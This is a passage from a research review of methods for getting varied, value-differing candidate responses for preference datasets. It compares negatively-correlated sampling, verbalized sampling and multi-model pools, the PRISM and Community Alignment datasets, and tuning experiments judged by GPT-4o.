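Ki and colleagues also estimated how well the models complement each other by counting a pair as correct whenever either model was. This raised accuracy by an average of 22.5%, from about 67% to about 82%. But even a random second guess helps. With three possible answers, a random guesser would be right on a third of the questions the first model got wrong, bringing the pair to about 78%. The choice of partner also made a large difference. Llama-3 scored 63.7% alone and would reach about 76% with a random guesser. It reached 87.5%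 with EXAONE-3, a Korean-English model, but only 72.9% with Aya-23, which covers 23 languages and was apparently wrong on many of the same stories.

These questions have correct answers, so the study measures knowledge of norms rather than variety of values. Debate is also a poor way to produce a candidate set, because it reduces two answers to one. The initial disagreements would be more useful to annotators than the final decision.

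*Modular Pluralism* (2024) combines a general-purpose model with a pool of smaller models trained on texts from particular communities. The paper reports better results on pluralistic alignment across many models and datasets. Pooling should help here because training on different communities' texts should make the models differ in how often they take each stance. Ordinary chat models aren't designed to differ in this way, so the result doesn't show that pooling them would work as well.

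The main difficulty is getting the data. The community models are small, at about 7 billion parameters each, but each one needs text that represents its community. *Modular Pluralism* reused existing collections and acknowledges that gathering such text at scale could be difficult. People who belong to several communities are also hard to represent. A model trained on religious texts and another trained on texts from young people may both misrepresent a young religious person.

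## Experiments that ask one model for several viewpoints

One model can often write both religious and secular condolences if the prompt asks for them, so a developer who wants both may not need separate models. Researchers have tried several ways to get more variety from one model, but only some checked whether the responses differed in stance.

### Negatively-correlated sampling in practice

Zhang and colleagues do NC sampling with a two-sentence prompt. It begins "Generate four responses that represent diverse values" and tells the model how to mark the start of each response. The model writes all four in one pass, so it can take the earlier responses into account as it writes each new one.

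To collect data from people, the team gave the model a more detailed instruction. They told it not to open with phrases like "As a X", because annotators might judge the label instead of the advice. They also required each response to be self-contained, since a reply that begins "On the other hand" makes sense only next to another reply.

Averaged across models, coverage of traditional values rose from 15% with temperature sampling to 60% with the short prompt, and coverage of survival values rose from 30% to 53%. The prompt mentions neither kind of value, but it probably made both more common overall, as well as spreading them across more sets. Still, 40% of sets had no traditional response, and 47% had no survival response.

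NC sampling's result is more impressive for traditional values than for survival values, because drawing responses from the 21 models at random could in principle match it only on survival values.

The comparison also makes two changes at once, having the model write the responses together and mentioning values in the prompt. Asking for four "different" responses without mentioning values would help show how much each change contributes.

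### Four replies to a procrastinator

The paper's appendix lists sets of candidate responses from six models to the request "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" With temperature sampling, GPT-4o agreed to chat all four times. With NC sampling, its four responses differed on whether the user should be putting the task off.

The first agrees to chat and treats procrastination as a sign that the user needs a break or some company. The second suggests using the conversation to plan the task. The third proposes starting with just five minutes of work and warns that chatting "might be another way to delay". The fourth agrees to chat because "Life isn't all about productivity".

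Two of these responses favour rest and two favour work, so an annotator who values diligence can choose one that reflects that value. In the team's survey, the response labelled "traditional" for this prompt also praised diligence. A choice between the third and fourth responses therefore gives some information about values.

The method worked less well with Qwen2.5-72B. All four of its NC responses agree to chat and present the break as good for the user. One says that work can wait and another says that the user can return to it with renewed energy, but none questions the delay. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's set splits much like GPT-4o's. No response in the six sets mentions faith, family or money.

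### Opinions for and against a statement

An earlier method makes the model take both sides. In *How Far Can We Extract Diverse Perspectives from Large Language Models?*, Hayati, Lee and colleagues (2023) gave models statements such as "It's good to be a hard worker" and asked for as many opinions as possible from different people. Each opinion had to include "Agree" or "Disagree", a few words naming the criteria behind it, and an explanation. GPT-4 agreed with the statement on grounds such as productivity and self-esteem, and disagreed on grounds such as burnout and lost family time.

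This method does change stance, because the prompt requires it. When people checked a sample, over 99% of the opinions matched the stance attached to them. But the method needs a statement to agree or disagree with, and most everyday requests don't contain one.

Asking for criteria was also supposed to make the reasons more varied, but the benefit depended on the model. For statements about social norms, the average embedding distance between reasons rose from 0.19 to 0.27 with GPT-3, but only from 0.388 to 0.392 with GPT-4. When GPT-4 had no example to follow, asking for criteria lowered the distance from 0.32 to 0.29. Hayati and colleagues suspect that the unexplained request for criteria confused GPT-4.

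They also had crowd workers write opinions on the same statements and used GPT-4 to group the criteria by meaning. GPT-4's opinions had 11–26% fewer distinct criteria per statement than people's, so the abstract slightly overstates the result when it calls this "on par with human". GPT-4 generally produced more distinct criteria than a single person but fewer than two or more people together.

### Views that models can write but rarely do

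Zhang and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in models' default behaviour, not in a lack of knowledge about different values. The procrastination example supports this. Both conditions used GPT-4o, and the NC prompt didn't mention that some people value diligence. The model could already write a reply that reflected this value, but when asked for one response, it usually offered to chat. This shows that the model can produce a recognisable version of the view, but not that it can answer as someone who holds the view would.

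Preference tuning may help to explain the gap between what models can write and what they usually write. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper by a different team, argue that annotators favour familiar text. They model the reward for a response as

reward = true quality + α × log(probability under the base model) + noise,

where the base model is the model before tuning. If α is positive, then of two equally good responses, the more predictable one gets the higher reward. The team tested this on 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. The two responses in each pair had the same rating for correctness, and the team examined which got the higher rating for helpfulness. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

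Tuning then exaggerates whatever was already common. Among equally good responses, the tuned model's probabilities are proportional to the base model's probabilities raised to the power

γ = 1 + α/β,

where β is the strength of the penalty for straying from the base model. Suppose the base model has only two replies to a grieving user, a secular one that it gives 80% of the time and a religious one that it gives 20% of the time. If γ is 3, the religious reply falls to about 1.5%, even though annotators think the two are equally good.

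The estimate of α may be too high, because equally correct answers can differ in quality. Clear writing is probably more predictable than muddled writing, so some of the apparent preference for familiar text could be a preference for clarity. Tuning also may not be the only cause of narrow responses. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues found that chat templates, the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, reduce the range of responses even at high temperatures.

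### Asking for responses with probabilities

Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose a remedy called verbalized sampling, in which the user asks a model for several responses and a probability for each. They reason that the most typical answer to "tell me a joke about coffee" is a stock joke, while the most typical answer to a request for a distribution of jokes is a varied set. One version of the prompt limits responses to those with probabilities below 0.10, which pushes the model towards unusual ones.

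Their example with American states shows the intended effect. When asked for one state at a time, the model repeatedly named states like California and Texas. When asked for a distribution, it gave probabilities that, averaged over ten trials, closely matched how often each state appeared in a large collection of training text.

In poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling gave 1.6 to 2.1 times the semantic diversity of asking for one response at a time. More capable models gained more, the reverse of what Hayati and colleagues found when prompting with criteria. The experiments also covered simulated dialogues, open-ended questions and synthetic training data, but none tested whether the method varies the stance a model takes. It changes content, such as which US state a model names, but the experiments don't show whether it would produce a religious condolence.

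Asking for probabilities may not help much. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the answers to simple questions. GPT-4o's first 100 answers included 93% of the valid ones with the plain request and 87% when the prompt also asked for probabilities. With the instructions in the system prompt, the figures were 76% and 78%. The paper concludes that verbalized sampling performs about as well as the plain request, or worse. If so, most of the benefit comes from asking for several responses together, which NC sampling also does.

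### Rewording the request

Schaeffer and colleagues asked for one response at a time and varied the wording of the request. They tested five alternatives to "Write a metaphor about" a topic, using 12 topics and 15 models. One asked for a creative metaphor, another for an original one that avoids clichés, and a third for one inspired by an unexpected domain. The fourth told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. The fifth told it to consider what most language models would write and then take a different approach.

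All five rewordings raised the diversity of the embeddings. The poet prompt had the largest effect, increasing the effective rank of the pooled responses (roughly the number of directions in which their embeddings vary) from 44 to 120. The rewordings mainly made each model's own responses more varied and did less to separate the models from one another. By one of the three measures, the models' average responses were no further apart than before.

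The evidence on ideas is weaker. A language model labelled each response by its main idea, and the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest rewordings. But the effective number of ideas, which gives rare ideas less weight than common ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not a statistically significant change. The labelling model also couldn't classify 39–45% of the reworded responses, compared with 20% of the originals, so the true number of ideas is uncertain.

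Rewording therefore made the dominant metaphor less common without clearly adding new ones. The study didn't test stance, and its prompts asked for originality. That is a poor substitute for asking for other values, because a condolence message can be startlingly original and still be secular.

### Reasoning in another language

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, made models reason in languages other than English and then answer in English. They did this by starting the reasoning with a translation of "Okay, the user is asking" and the answer with a statement that the reply would be in English.

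On a set of open-ended questions, 15 answers from Qwen3-8B included about 4.3 distinct ones when it reasoned in English. Reasoning in a different language for each answer raised this to about 6.6. Reasoning in languages other than English lowered answer quality, as scored by another model, by only one or two points out of 100.

Xu and Zhang also gave models 282 multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey, so theirs is one of the few studies of such methods to measure values directly. They scored how evenly 15 answers to a question were spread over its options, from 0 if all the answers were the same to 100 if the model chose every option equally often.

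| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | DeepSeek-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in English | 40 | 32 | 40 | 52 |
| Higher temperature | 39 | 33 | 44 | 60 |
| Asking for a novel answer | 53 | 38 | 53 | 55 |
| Translating the question into 15 languages | 52 | 45 | 46 | 67 |
| Reasoning in 15 languages | 59 | 48 | 50 | 73 |

Reasoning in 15 languages gave the widest spread with three of the four models. With Qwen3-32B, adding "Please try to provide a novel answer" gave a wider spread.

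Changing the reasoning language changes the positions that models take on values questions, at least when the questions are multiple-choice. It is harder to say whether the resulting variety is useful. A model that ignored the question and picked among four options at random would score above 90 on Xu and Zhang's measure, which they acknowledge is only a proxy for pluralism. Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that the values in models' survey answers often don't match those in their free text, and preference data consist of free text.

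### Mixing the base model back in

In *Mind the Gap*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) tried to restore variety without changing the prompt. They first measured where in training models lose it, using stories written for 53 prompts from an online writing forum. In two families of models whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training, DPO caused the largest loss.

Their remedy, conformative decoding, runs the tuned model and its base model side by side. For each candidate next word, it computes

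score = γ × log(probability under tuned model) + (1 − γ) × log(probability under base model).

γ sets the balance between the two models, and the experiments set it to 0.5. Suppose the next word in a condolence could be either "faith" or "time". The tuned model gives "faith" a 10% chance and the base model gives it 30%. After mixing, its chance is about 18%.

To avoid incoherent text, the method considers only the most probable words that together make up 95% of the tuned model's probability. If the tuned model gives "time" a 96% chance and "faith" 4%, the method drops "faith" before the mixing starts. It can therefore strengthen a minority stance that is still fairly likely after tuning, but it may do nothing for one that tuning has made very rare.

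Four of the five models tested wrote more varied stories for the same prompt, though Peeperkorn and colleagues call the gains modest. The fifth, Llama 3.1 8B, became less varied in its wording. All the measures used word sequences or embeddings, so the study shows more variety in the wording and general content of fiction but doesn't test whether the stories take different stances.

### The risk of caricature

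NC sampling has the most direct evidence of changing the stance of everyday replies, but it can express a stance in a way that nobody who holds it would want. Asked for diverse values, a model might write a religious condolence full of stock piety. One of Llama's NC responses to the procrastinator opens "As someone who values productivity", which sounds more like a character introducing itself than like advice. The fuller instruction bans such openings, but that doesn't stop the rest of the reply from being stereotyped.

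A caricatured stance could harm a preference dataset more than a missing one. Suppose a religious annotator gives a reply 1 point for being religious but takes off 2 for being clumsy. A clumsy religious reply then scores -1, while a plain secular reply scores 0. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the annotator picks the secular reply 73% of the time, and the dataset records a religious person preferring secular comfort. If every religious reply in the dataset is clumsy in the same way, collecting more comparisons cannot separate dislike of the clumsiness from dislike of religion.

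The coverage figures can't rule out that the responses are caricatures. The GPT-4o judge only picks the more traditional of two responses, and a caricature passes that test easily. The survey gives some reason for concern because participants often preferred Llama's default reply to the ones written to reflect particular values, though they may have preferred it for other reasons.

Some evidence also suggests that models represent groups too uniformly. Zhang and colleagues cite research that found models produce homogeneous output when they simulate the viewpoints of demographic groups. Hayati and colleagues found that GPT-4's opinions resembled people's in meaning, but that some of the criteria it used most often were not the ones people considered important. Models can also fail in the opposite way, as in the conversations Atif and colleagues studied, where fewer than half of the simulated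 people clearly expressed their assigned values.

NC sampling may be less prone to stereotypes than these simulations, because it doesn't ask the model to speak for a group. GPT-4o's four replies to the procrastinator all read like things a friend might say. But six published sets of replies to one light-hearted request are weak evidence, and requests about religion or family duty would be a harder test. Researchers could check for stereotypes by asking people who hold a value whether they would want the reply meant to express it.

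### Who decides which values count

Asking for "diverse values" leaves the choice of values to the model. For the procrastinator, the models mostly contrasted work with rest, which is a sensible choice. For a grieving user, a model might contrast stoicism with talking about one's feelings, without any response mentioning God. The candidate responses would then differ in values but still omit the value that mattered to a religious annotator.

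Zhang and colleagues admit that their positive result is weaker than their negative one because success on two value dimensions doesn't show that NC sampling captures other kinds of disagreement. They are somewhat reassured by the printed candidate sets, which often vary in ways that don't fit neatly into either dimension.

A developer can instead name the dimension, as the team did when preparing the survey responses. This gives more control, but the developer has to know in advance which disagreements matter, and four responses can cover only one or two.

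Using several models could help here in a way it doesn't with ordinary sampling. If different models choose different values to vary, a developer could ask each in turn for a diverse set, so that one model's idea of the relevant disagreement doesn't shape the whole dataset. The six sets for the procrastinator give only slight support for this, since most of them are about the same question of work and rest.

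## Two datasets collected from people

PRISM and Community Alignment were both built to record people's conflicting preferences about chatbot replies. To get varied replies, PRISM used many models, while Community Alignment used one model and prompted it for replies with different values.

### PRISM

In late 2023, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Participants filled in a survey about their background, their values and what they wanted from a chatbot. The team then asked each of them to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something that mattered to their values, and two about something controversial in their community. They collected 8,011 conversations.

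In the first turn, up to four models from a pool of 21 answered the participant's message. The participant rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the team recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model, and in every later turn the participant rated two of its responses.

PRISM therefore compares different models only in first turns, which make up 29% of its 27,172 comparisons. The other 71% compare two responses from the same model. Kirk and colleagues found that the responses in these same-model pairs were more alike in style and content, and that participants gave them closer scores.

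The team also told the models to answer in 50 words or fewer, so that participants wouldn't favour a response for its length.

### Community Alignment

Zhang and colleagues collected the Community Alignment dataset in 2025 through a data-labelling company. Their 3,603 annotators lived in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Each conversation lasted two to four turns, and in each turn the annotator picked the best of four responses.

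Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote all the responses. In the first turn, three came from NC sampling and the fourth was the model's default reply. In later turns, all four came from NC sampling. Including the default lets researchers check how often people prefer it to the responses written to show different values. But the team told the model to keep the default short and didn't do this for the other three, so length could affect that comparison.

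Annotators began with pre-written prompts and then wrote their own. For 2,582 of the pre-written prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of candidates. Those judgments alone make up at least 11% of the dataset. Verhoeven and colleagues put the share of pre-written prompts at about 2%. That is too low as a share of comparisons, but they may have counted each distinct prompt once.

Annotators also explained their choice in 44% of comparisons. PRISM's participants commented only once per conversation, after it had ended.

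To catch careless annotators, the team planted tests in the training tasks. For example, the prompt might be a request for a school science essay, and the responses an essay, a recipe, a joke and advice on booking a cruise. The team removed more than 350 people who failed several of its quality checks.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500, born in 75 countries | 3,603, in five countries |
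| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Source of responses | 21 models, then the preferred one | One model, with NC sampling |
| Judgment | Score for each response | Best of four |
| Median comparisons per person | 19 | 67 |
| People judging each prompt | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
| Demographically balanced subset | 473 people (US and UK) | 2,215 people (all five countries) |

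### Problems with recruitment

Zhang and colleagues wanted their annotators to match each country's generative AI users on age, gender, education and ethnicity. They fell well short and are unusually frank about why.

People over 55 had so much trouble with the annotation software that they needed help by live video call, and their work was often late or incomplete. All annotators needed some English, because the instructions were in English and the company's managers had to be able to check the written explanations. This probably made it harder to recruit people with less education outside the United States. In India, 69% of the annotators were men and 74% were under 35.

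The team ran a second wave of recruitment aimed at the groups it had missed. It then selected a balanced subset of 2,215 people. In every country, the subset's proportions by age, gender and ethnicity are within ten percentage points of the targets, and mostly within five.

The subset is not balanced on education or politics. In each country, between 71% and 79% of its members had completed post-secondary education. Among its American members, 34% described themselves as left-leaning and 15% as right-leaning, which is slightly more lopsided than the full American sample. These imbalances matter because the dataset is meant to capture both traditional and secular values, and the Inglehart-Welzel dimensions correlate with political divides. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating the subset as fully representative.

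PRISM's sample has similar problems. Kirk and colleagues recruited British and American samples to match census data on age, gender and ethnicity, and set up separate studies in 33 other countries so that a few large workforces wouldn't dominate. Even so, over 65% of the participants were white and over 40% came from the United States or Britain, as *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) points out.

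### Topics missing from the shared prompts

Llama also drafted Community Alignment's pre-written prompts. The team told it to avoid politics, physical health, mental and emotional health, misinformation, hate speech and human rights, among other subjects. The resulting 1,146 English prompts cover tasks such as writing, travel, shopping, planning and career advice, and professionals translated them into the other four languages. The team's example of a prompt that divides people, "I'm struggling with a loss", might not have qualified, because it concerns emotional health.

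Annotators could raise these subjects in their own prompts, and the instructions suggested religion, family and politics. But only the person who wrote such a prompt judged the responses to it. The best evidence of how much people disagree therefore comes from the prompts with ten or more judges, which leave out many of the most contentious subjects.

PRISM has the opposite problem. About a third of its conversations were supposed to be about controversial topics, but no two participants judged the same responses in those conversations.

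### What each design can reveal

Suppose ten people see the same four condolence messages, and six pick a secular one while four pick a religious one. Community Alignment can record this as a disagreement over the same set of responses. In PRISM, all ten would have written their own prompts and seen different responses, so a researcher couldn't easily tell whether their choices differed because of their preferences or their prompts.

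Community Alignment also has more data on each person, with a median of 67 comparisons, which helps researchers learn individual preferences. That still isn't many if only a few of them involve the value being studied.

PRISM's scores can show that a participant dislikes every response, which a forced choice cannot show. For example, a religious user who sees four secular condolences can score all of them below 30. The developer can then see that something is missing, though not what. Community Alignment would record that dissatisfaction only if the person mentioned it in an explanation. However, people use sliders differently, so a 30 from one participant may mean the same as a 50 from another. Developers also lose the record of dissatisfaction if they convert the scores into pairs for DPO or an ordinary reward model.

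PRISM can show which models people prefer and link those preferences to what they said they wanted in a survey. In the survey, participants mostly agreed that a chatbot should be factual, but they were widely split on whether it should reflect their values, with an average rating of 54 out of 100. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised tuning, uses this background material to build user profiles. One participant, a retired man, wrote that "people are stronger when in unity". A model could use a statement like this even if none of the responses he rated were about unity.

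Community Alignment can't be used to compare models, because all its replies come from one model. The dataset also reflects that model's tendencies, including any tendency to write religious replies clumsily. Using a pool of models would reduce this problem, as long as some of them wrote religious replies at all.

Comparing the two datasets can't show which source of variety works better, because they also differ in participants, prompts, languages, response lengths and dates. Showing that would take an experiment that changes only the candidate responses.

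### How much the choice of raters matters

Both projects worked hard to recruit varied people. Two other studies tested whether recruiting varied people changes the outcome when the responses stay the same.

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) had 1,095 Americans and Germans rate responses to prompts about gender. All the responses came from one model without safety training. On 85% of the responses, raters gave different scores for the same quality. Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. The 18% and 27% are probably differences in odds rather than in points on the scale, given the team's statistical model.

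The team then tuned seven models on ratings from different groups. Models tuned on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those tuned on conservatives' ratings. Models tuned on women's ratings scored about 3.5 points lower on toxicity than those tuned on men's.

So the choice of raters had a measurable but modest effect. It's less clear that the differences are improvements, because GPT-4o-mini did the scoring. If it scores emotional awareness more as liberals would than as conservatives would, it would give higher scores to the model tuned on liberals' ratings. Its 85% agreement with expert judgments doesn't rule this out, since the experts may also judge emotional awareness more as liberals would.

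The way the team combined the ratings made a bigger difference than who gave them.

| Ratings used for tuning | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| Average rating for each response | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| First rater only | 0.146 |
| Only responses with full agreement | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives. Part of the effect may come from the amount of data, since using every rating gives about three times as many examples as using one per response, and requiring full agreement discards most responses. But averaging the ratings gives only one example per response and did almost as well as keeping them all. An average also hides who disagreed, so the benefit may come from measuring toxicity more finely rather than from preserving minority views.

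*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test with images. Its dataset, DIVE, contains 1,000 pairs of a prompt and a generated image. The 637 raters came from 30 groups defined by age, gender and ethnicity, and each pair had raters from 20 to 30 of those groups.

Differences between broad groups were small. When asked how harmful they personally found an image, Black raters gave a higher score than white raters 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Women gave a higher score than men 55% of the time, and the youngest raters gave a higher score than the oldest 50.3% of the time. The gaps for ethnicity and gender narrowed when raters were asked how harmful others would find the image.

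Small average differences can still change decisions. Rastogi and colleagues simulated safety reviews in which five raters decide whether an image is safe. Of the 450 images in the bias category, panels of Black, Latino or South Asian raters each flagged 24 to 28 (about 6%) that panels drawn from everyone else would probably have passed. Raters trained in safety policy also missed many of the bias problems the diverse raters found. The team had no demographic data on the policy raters, so it couldn't tell whether their training or their backgrounds explained this.

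These figures probably overstate how often rater diversity matters, because the team favoured images that the policy raters had already disagreed on. Balancing a panel on demographics is a rough way to get different opinions, since agreement within most groups was only slightly higher than agreement between groups. Young Black raters were the clearest exception, agreeing with one another almost 1.4 times as much as with everyone else.

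Both studies changed only the judges, and even a varied panel can't choose a response that no model has written.

### Criticism from a survey-based alternative

Agarwal and colleagues object that Community Alignment covers only three non-Western countries. They also argue that both datasets, Community Alignment and PRISM, mostly record preferences between generic chatbot responses without isolating the cultural values behind those preferences. The second criticism is fairer of PRISM than of Community Alignment, whose candidate responses were supposed to differ in values. But the model chose which values to vary, and nobody labelled the responses by value during data collection.

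Their alternative, PLURAL, starts from the answers people gave to a large international values survey. For each of 2,000 respondents in 20 countries, language models turned those answers into everyday dilemmas, each with a response the person would supposedly prefer and one they wouldn't. This produced about 500,000 comparisons. The method guarantees that the two responses differ in stance, but no respondent saw them, so the preferences are a model's inference.

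The team tuned a small Llama model on each dataset and compared its answers with published cultural profiles of countries. Community Alignment gave moderate gains for India and none for Brazil, while PLURAL reduced the error for all five countries tested. When people in India judged which response was more typical of their country's values, they chose the PLURAL model's response over the Community Alignment model's 62% of the time. In Brazil the figure was 52%, which was not significantly different from chance.

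This is a poor test of Community Alignment because it measures whether a model moves towards a country's average, whereas the dataset was meant to capture disagreement within countries. If half of Brazil's annotators pull a model towards tradition and half pull it away, the average may hardly move.

### Flattery and individual differences

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, asked whether people reward chatbots for agreeing with them. They used a language model to grade how far each response validated the user's claims, then calculated how much more often people preferred the more validating response than the less validating one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, an older dataset from Anthropic, and 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between models. In Community Alignment, which three of the researchers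 had also worked on, it was only 1.5.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Community Alignment's instructions encouraged annotators to think about their values. The candidate responses may also be part of the explanation, because in 70% of the pairs they were equally validating. But this can't explain all of it, because among the pairs that differed, people preferred the more validating response about 52% of the time in Community Alignment and 59% in the other two datasets.

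A more serious challenge comes from Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*. They tested whether knowing who is choosing helps to predict the choice. Their reward for person u is

reward = e · V(w + d(u)),

where e is the response's embedding, V is a set of directions in the embedding space, w holds the weights that everyone shares and d(u) holds the person's own adjustments. Setting every d(u) to zero gives everyone the same preferences.

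The model correctly predicted about 67% of held-out choices by 200 English-language annotators from Community Alignment, compared with 64% for the reward model it was built on. Removing the personal adjustments changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The result was the same for annotators with 250 or more pairs of responses, so a shortage of data is an unlikely explanation. The team found no reliable benefit from personal adjustments in PRISM either, though PRISM has far less data per person.

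The method does work when strong individual preferences are present. With simulated people whose tastes conflicted, predictions based on a person's own preferences were 40 percentage points more accurate than those based on someone else's. When the team planted a preference in PRISM's data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%.

This suggests that most choices in both datasets reflect shared tastes, such as liking clear and useful answers. It doesn't show that annotators have the same values. The embeddings came from a reward model trained to judge general quality, so they may have lost much of the information about stance. The planted preferences were designed to be visible in the embeddings. Eldagla and colleagues accept that weaker or differently encoded preferences could still exist.

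Researchers could check more directly whether people's choices follow stable values by labelling the stance of each response to the prompts that ten or more people judged.

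## Training experiments on which candidate sets teach a viewpoint

Zhang and colleagues tested whether more varied candidate sets change what a model learns by tuning Llama models on the same prompts with three kinds of candidate set. Models tuned on responses from 21 models learned traditional and survival values slightly better than those tuned on independent responses from one model, while models tuned on NC samples from one model learned them far better. The difference between independent and NC responses from one model is solid evidence that NC sampling helped. The comparison with 21 models is weaker evidence because those responses also differed in length and age.

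### One set of prompts, three candidate sets

The team used the opening prompts of PRISM's conversations, with 5,463 for training and 608 for testing. Each prompt had four candidate responses. In the first version of the dataset, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote the four responses independently at a temperature of 1. The second version kept PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 models. In the third, Llama wrote all four together, using the short NC prompt that asks for "diverse values".

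No people chose between the responses. Instead, a judge built on GPT-4o compared them in pairs and picked the one that best expressed a target value. The team did this separately for traditional, secular-rational, survival and self-expression values, then tried to move two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, towards each value with four methods:

- Prompt steering leaves the model as it is and shows it ten training prompts with the chosen responses.
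- SFT uses only the chosen responses.
- DPO starts from the SFT model and contrasts each chosen response with the three rejected ones.
- GRPO also starts from the SFT model. It rewards a new response when the judge prefers it to a randomly picked candidate from the dataset.

The same judge then compared each tuned model's responses with the original model's. A win rate of 0.5 means no overall movement towards the target value. These are the win rates for the 8B model after DPO:

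| Target value | One model, independent | 21 models | One model, NC sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 0.489 | 0.563 | 0.812 |
| Survival | 0.509 | 0.616 | 0.808 |
| Self-expression | 0.676 | 0.632 | 0.958 |
| Secular-rational | 0.528 | 0.527 | 0.701 |

Using 21 models helped a little with the two values that models rarely express by default, but not with the other two. The gain was about a quarter of NC sampling's for traditional values and about a third for survival values. The 70B model also gained little from the 21-model responses. Its win rate for traditional values after DPO was 0.498 with one model, 0.529 with 21 and 0.816 with NC sampling.

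Zhang and colleagues conclude that the usual methods "cannot learn" these preferences from independently sampled responses, even from 21 models. That claim is too strong for the 21-model set. Its win rate for traditional values was 0.563, with a standard error of 0.007, so it is very unlikely to be above 0.5 by chance.

The standard errors also allow a rough estimate of how often the judge declared a tie. If each test prompt counts once and a tie counts as half a win, the model tuned on the 21-model set was more traditional than the original on about 13% of prompts, less traditional on about 1%, and tied on nearly all the rest. With NC sampling, the tuned model was more traditional on about 63% of prompts. Tuning on the 21-model set therefore moved the 8B model in the right direction, but only on a small share of prompts.

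### Exceptions to the headline result

Zhang and colleagues report that NC sampling improved every method for every value, and it gave the highest win rate in 31 of the 32 combinations of method, model and value. Six of the 24 models fine-tuned with NC sampling scored below 65%, although the paper reports win rates of around 70–90% for fine-tuned models. Five of those six were trained towards secular-rational values, for which SFT reached only 57.0% with the 8B model and 55.3% with the 70B model.

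This is likely because the original models already lean secular-rational, which leaves little room to move further in that direction. By the same rough estimate, about three quarters of the comparisons for the 8B SFT model were ties. A low win rate here doesn't necessarily mean the candidate sets lacked useful variety.

Prompt steering towards survival values was the clearest failure.

| Candidate set | 8B model | 70B model |
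|---|---|---|
| One model, independent | 0.401 | 0.433 |
| 21 models | 0.494 | 0.523 |
| One model, NC sampling | 0.428 | 0.530 |

With the 8B model, the win rate was below 0.5 with all three sets, and the 21-model set did better than NC sampling. Attempts to steer the model towards survival values mostly made it more self-expressive.

The results for the opposite target help explain this. A win rate of 0.401 for survival values is the same as 0.599 for self-expression, and the 8B model scored 0.609 when the team steered it towards self-expression with the same kind of candidate set. The model shifted towards self-expression by almost the same amount whichever value the ten examples were supposed to show, so the examples taught it almost nothing. Something common to both prompts must have caused the shift, possibly the instruction to "personalize" responses to the user, since personalization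 fits with an emphasis on individual choice.

With NC sampling, the corresponding self-expression scores were 0.572 when the target was survival and 0.770 when it was self-expression. So the examples made a difference, but not enough to overcome the shift in the 8B model. A developer who looked only at the survival result would wrongly conclude that NC sampling had taught the model nothing.

### Simulated choices

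The judge was more helpful than a typical annotator because it chose by one value on every prompt, regardless of whether a response was useful. This strengthens the negative result. If the judge's choices from a candidate set can't teach a model much, ordinary people's choices are unlikely to teach it more.

It weakens the positive result for the same reason. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) found that only 11.4% of people's feedback explicitly gave value alignment as the reason for a preference. The share did not rise steadily as the values in the two responses grew further apart, since people often cared more about helpfulness, accuracy or style. Suppose that values decide 11.4% of a traditional person's choices between a traditional response and a secular one, and that the rest are random. They would pick the traditional response only about 56% of the time. A model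 could still learn from these choices, but it would need far more comparisons than from a judge that always picks the traditional response.

People don't always mention every reason for a choice, so 11.4% may understate how much values matter. Even so, the NC win rates are best read as what candidate sets can teach under ideal conditions. Zhang and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with the human choices in Community Alignment.

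### One judge for labelling and scoring

The team deliberately used the same judge to label the training data and score the tuned models. On 120 hand-labelled comparisons, the judge was about 86% accurate for traditional versus secular-rational values and 78% for survival versus self-expression. The team argues that these errors don't undermine the experiment, because it tests whether a model can learn the judge's preferences, whatever they are. That is a good argument about learnability, but a high win rate could partly reflect features that the judge wrongly associates with a value.

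The paper prints some of the tuned models' answers to the question "Is organic food better and healthier than GMOs?" After DPO towards secular-rational values, the 8B model trained on one model's independent responses wrote a long list of pros and cons. The version trained on the 21-model set said it "cannot make value judgments" and gave a short, balanced summary. The NC version began "From a Scientific Standpoint:" and called the superiority of organic food "a myth".

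The NC version clearly learned to take a side and to announce its perspective. It also made the dubious claim that genetic modification is "a natural process" that has occurred in the wild for millions of years. A judge looking for secular-rational values might reward the scientific label as well as the argument. Community Alignment's fuller prompt banned openings that announce a perspective, so models trained on that dataset may do this less. Win rates don't measure accuracy or usefulness, so they can't show whether the tuned models became worse assistants.

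### Differences between the candidate sets

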